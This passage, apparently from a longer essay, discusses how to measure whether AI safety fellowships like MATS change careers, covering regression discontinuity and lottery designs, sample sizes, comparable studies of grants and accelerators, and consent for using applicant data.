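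Suppose a fellowship marks applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Researchers then look up an equal number of people from each band of scores.

| Application score (invented) | Decision | Working full-time on AI safety 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | Rejected | 40% |
| 60–64 | Rejected | 45% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 50% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 70% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 75% |
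| 80–84 | Admitted | 80% |

On average, 75% of the fellows and 45% of the rejected applicants are in the field, a gap of 30 percentage points. But in both groups, that share rises by 5 points with each higher score band. Comparing only the two bands next to the cutoff reduces the gap to 20 points. Those bands still differ by five marks on average, so the researchers extend the trend on each side to the cutoff. The trends reach 52.5% for rejected applicants and 67.5% for fellows at that point, so the estimated effect is 15 points, half the original gap.

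The calculation fits both lines at once:

outcome = a + τ × admitted + b × (score − cutoff) + c × admitted × (score − cutoff)

Here "admitted" is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else, b is the slope below the cutoff, c is any change in slope above it, and τ is the jump. In the example, τ is 15 points, b is 1 point per mark and c is 0.

The estimate will be biased if staff raise the scores of applicants they like from 69 to 70 to get them over the cutoff. Researchers can look for a cluster of scores just above the cutoff and check that applicants on both sides had similar experience when they applied. Fitting straight lines to a curved trend can also create a false jump at the cutoff.

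The auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety as the main outcome and publication as the second, since both are usually visible online. The time until someone's first safety job would be a better test of MATS, because the program emphasizes speed.

A programme that analyses its own past cohorts could try several outcomes and publish only the most flattering one. A commenter from global health pointed out that MATS could run the analysis privately and hand over the data only if it liked the result. To prevent this, researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and their methods before they see any data, and the person who looks up the careers should not know which applicants were admitted.

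### Near-misses and lotteries

A simpler study would compare, say, the 50 people who only just got in with the 50 rejected applicants who came closest, without fitting lines. It needs fewer people but slightly overstates the programme's effect, giving 20 points instead of 15 in the invented example. Matching the two groups on earlier publications and experience would remove some of this excess.

One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they were doing. Surveying 300 of them would cost $15,000, less than the stipend of one winter 2027 MATS fellow.

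A lottery removes the problem of unequal groups. A fellowship with 100 places could let mentors fill 80 with their clear favourites, then draw the last 20 at random from 40 applicants whom the mentors consider about equally good. The winners and losers would differ only by chance. J-PAL (2026), a research centre known for experiments of this kind, describes the standard design as randomly choosing who is offered the training. Researchers then compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not. Leaving out people who declined would remove applicants with better options from the group that got offers, but not from the other group.

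Some commenters thought it unfair that an excellent candidate could miss out by chance at a critical point in their career. Others replied that the ranking of the best applicants is already mostly noise, so a lottery would only make the role of chance explicit. That is a good answer for borderline applicants but not for clear favourites, so the draw should leave the favourites out. One person suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate showing that they had been good enough. This would also improve the study, because both groups could show employers the same proof of selection, and any remaining difference between them would be more likely to come from the fellowship.

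### What such studies have found elsewhere

Dutch scientists who have recently finished a doctorate can apply for a Veni grant of up to €250,000, and everyone ranked above a cutoff gets one. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
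|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it, but the two groups' publications and citations did not differ measurably. Since the grant changed careers without measurably changing research, a fellowship study should measure both.

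The near-misses also applied less often for a mid-career grant. If they had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate as those who did apply, about 15% of them would have won one instead of 10%. So perhaps a third of the gap came from people giving up. A similar study of MATS might find a jump in safety jobs that is partly due to the harm of rejection. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near-misses how close they came, which a fellowship could easily do.

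The Dutch result may be unusually large. Across 14 funding programmes from six funders in Canada and Europe, 20% of applicants just above the funding line won further grants, compared with 18% of those just below. Most of those programmes had no strict line, so this comparison is rougher than the Dutch one.

A study of start-ups bears more directly on what mentorship adds. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gives about 100 young companies at a time roughly $40,000 each and six months of shared office space. About a fifth of them also get into a smaller "school" after pitching to judges. The school offers founders a monthly 30-minute meeting with staff, other founders and industry experts, who set goals with them and check on their progress.

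Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, used both selection steps as cutoffs. Among 3,258 applicants, they found no evidence that money and office space alone helped companies raise funds, grow or survive. Within about five years, adding the school increased average funding per company from $37,000 to $112,000 and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people.

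If fellowships work the same way, mentored fellows should achieve more than people given only a grant and a desk. But the school also publicised its members and introduced them to important guests, so the gain may have come from prestige and contacts. Only 59 companies attended the school, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board. The most useful lesson for a fellowship may be that it can track rejected applicants, as Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee did through web searches and two surveys.

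### Where is the cutoff if mentors choose?

One objection to a discontinuity study of MATS is that mentors choose the fellows, not scores. In summer 2026 the central score mainly affected which applications the mentors saw. Researchers have a "fuzzy" version of the design for cases where a score changes only the chance of admission:

effect of admission = jump in outcomes / jump in the chance of admission

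If scoring just above the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of admission by 40 percentage points and the share who later work in the field by 6 points, then admission raises that share by 15 points (6 divided by 0.4). Dividing by a small number magnifies noise, so the method fails if the cutoff barely affects admission.

Applicants just above MATS's central cutoff seem to have had about the same chance of being ranked by a mentor as those just below it, which was close to zero. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people on the Empirical track who reached them in the ordinary way, and none of the 892 people whom the central review had turned down.

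The records are also inconsistent about what the line was. The 892 rejected applicants had an average score of 1.78, while the 14 who went forward averaged 0.06, so something other than this score must have affected the decision. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that, among the applicants who reached them, mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth but only 1.6% of the fourth-lowest tenth. Even if crossing the line raised the chance of a place by 19 percentage points, a fuzzy study would need about 28 times as many people as one in which everyone above the line got in.

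The mentors' rankings offer a better cutoff. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026. MATS offered places to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. Those 63 could serve as a comparison group, since a mentor had considered each of them good enough to rank. Researchers could compare the last people each stream accepted with the first ones on its waiting list, as Bol and colleagues did with grant applicants. Anyone who later got a place from the waiting list should stay in the comparison group, because moving them would bring back the selection effect.

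The study has to compare people within each stream, because mentors look for different things. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams, and the correlation between a stream's ranking and the central score ranged from −0.60 to +0.88. Many of those streams ranked ten people or fewer, so part of that range is due to chance.

### How many people would the study need?

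Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a randomised trial, the number of people in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share still in the field without the programme and p₂ is the share with it. For a rise from 60% to 80%, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 people.

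A regression discontinuity study needs more applicants than a randomized trial, because it fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the admission cutoff and estimates the gap between the lines at the cutoff, instead of comparing the averages of two whole groups. If the scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs four times as many.

| Rise in the share still in the field | Randomised trial, people per group | Discontinuity study, people per side |
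|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 80 | 320 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 75% to 80% | 1,090 | 4,360 |

The smaller rises may be more realistic, since many applicants would enter the field anyway. No single cohort at these programs is large enough for a discontinuity study. MATS accepts about 120 people at a time, Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, takes about 25, and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16.

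The Summer 2026 MATS round would be barely large enough for the simpler comparison, between the 126 people offered places and the 63 on the waiting list. Researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%. But the comparison includes everyone who got an offer, even the clear favourites, so part of any gap would come from selection rather than the fellowship.

A lottery for 20 places per cohort would need four cohorts to detect a rise from 60% to 80%, and 15 cohorts to detect a rise from 70% to 80%. At three cohorts a year, running 15 cohorts would take five years, plus 18 months of waiting.

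If the study stopped after one cohort, with 20 people per group, it would miss a real rise from 60% to 80% about seven times in ten, and critics might then claim that MATS does not work. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism warned of this. Another commenter replied that failing to find an effect is different from showing that there isn't one, and that even a small study can inform a decision if it reports the full range of plausible effects.

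Programmes can get larger samples by pooling applicants across cohorts or with other programmes. MATS could start with its own records, since it counted 7,022 completed applications across the five cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026. Five programmes could also reach 80 applicants per group if each supplied 16 borderline applicants on either side of the admissions cutoff.

Researchers shouldn't put everyone's scores on one scale, because 70 at one fellowship may mean something quite different at another. They should estimate the effect within each programme, then average the estimates and give more weight to the precise ones:

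pooled effect = Σ(effect / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

SE is each estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The result would describe a typical fellowship but could hide a large difference between a good one and a useless one.

### What a study at the cutoff would miss

A study of applicants near the admission cutoff may not show how much a programme helps its strongest participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good wrote that the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that such a study would leave them out. The auditor replied that exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to borderline ones.

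That is plausible for getting a job but less so for founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn was a strong candidate before MATS, and he claims he would not have found his colleagues elsewhere. A study at the cutoff could help a funder decide whether MATS should have 140 places instead of 120, but not whether MATS should exist. The ML4Good rater also thought that people near the bottom of the admitted group never turn out to be the best. The researcher who looked back at 60 newcomers found otherwise, so a large study would probably include a few exceptional people on both sides of the cutoff.

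Rejected applicants also get help elsewhere. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. If 30% of near-misses soon got into an equally good fellowship, a true effect of 20 points would appear as a gap of only 14. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the gap by 0.7, but only if they recorded every fellowship each person did. One commenter suggests assigning applicants at random between two programmes instead, which would show which works better without rejecting anyone.

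A study can test the programmes' own claims, which are mostly about jobs and papers. As Ryan Kidd points out, though, jobs and papers may be weak evidence of whether the world has become safer.

Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could judge the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme. The panel could also judge work by applicants who narrowly missed a place, without knowing who wrote each piece. But the safety researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed with each other about proposals, so each piece of work would need several judges.

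Comparing the same groups could show whether mentorship improves research taste. If fellows and near-misses took a test like MATS's admission test a year later, the difference in how much each group improved would show what the fellowship had taught the fellows.

### Time and mentors

Kidd argues that MATS has little time for experiments because he expects human-level AI within a few years, and he says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading jobs, take 6 to 18 months to appear. The global health commenter thought that measuring faster career progress might take three to five years.

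The auditor replied that urgency is a reason to use old data. A retrospective study would not require randomising applicants or changing any cohort. People who applied for winter 2024–25 or earlier have already passed the 18-month mark, so researchers could have results as soon as they had looked everyone up.

Kidd's objection to a lottery is stronger. Mentors volunteer their time, and he calls them MATS's main client. The best ones want only the best fellows, and MATS has no way to make them accept anyone else. But mentors could avoid most of this problem by naming two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise and letting MATS pick one at random. A mentor with a clear favourite would stay out of the lottery.

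He also asked what anyone would do with the answer. He thought it might help funders compare fellowships with other ways to spend money, or help MATS staff decide whether to work on something else. The commenter who proposed the trial thought it would also show how the programme helps, such as whether it gets people more jobs but not better ones.

Another commenter thought the programmes work, or at worst do no harm, so nobody should spend money on measuring whether they work. The commenter would instead pay a talented manager to improve them, guided by a short-term performance metric. But a fellowship needs to do more than avoid harm, because it uses mentors' time and tens of millions of dollars that could go to other safety work.

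### Consent, and asking employers

Applicants gave the programmes their information for admissions decisions. The auditor says that a programme that wants to use it for research should either ask applicants for permission or document why its legitimate interests justify the new use. The researchers should work with coded records instead of names and publish nothing about individuals.

Asking people for consent after a rejection could also bias the results, because those who are still in AI safety may be more willing to give it. A tick box on the application form would avoid this, since nobody would know the outcome yet. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a consent-based database of applicants and participants that several programmes could use to pool their records.

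Even a perfect lottery would not measure displacement, because it tracks fellowship applicants and not the people they beat to a job. To measure it, the auditor would ask hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the alumnus had not applied.

Managers may exaggerate how much better their choice was, so they should rate the finalists before making an offer. They could also estimate what it would have cost to find the same person without the fellowship. That saving is a benefit even if the fellow would have entered the field anyway. MATS already interviews hiring managers about the people they need, so it could easily add these questions. Data on how long jobs stay vacant and how often employers readvertise them would show which kinds of researcher are actually scarce.

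### Has anyone started?

No mentored fellowship seems to have announced a study like this by early December 2026. The closest is the comparison group ML4Good plans for its next bootcamp. Kidd has not said whether MATS's updated impact analysis will include rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of MATS, is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its grantees track their results, and it could ask for the tick box now. MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December, and each round without the tick box adds about 2,000 people whom researchers would have to contact later for permission.
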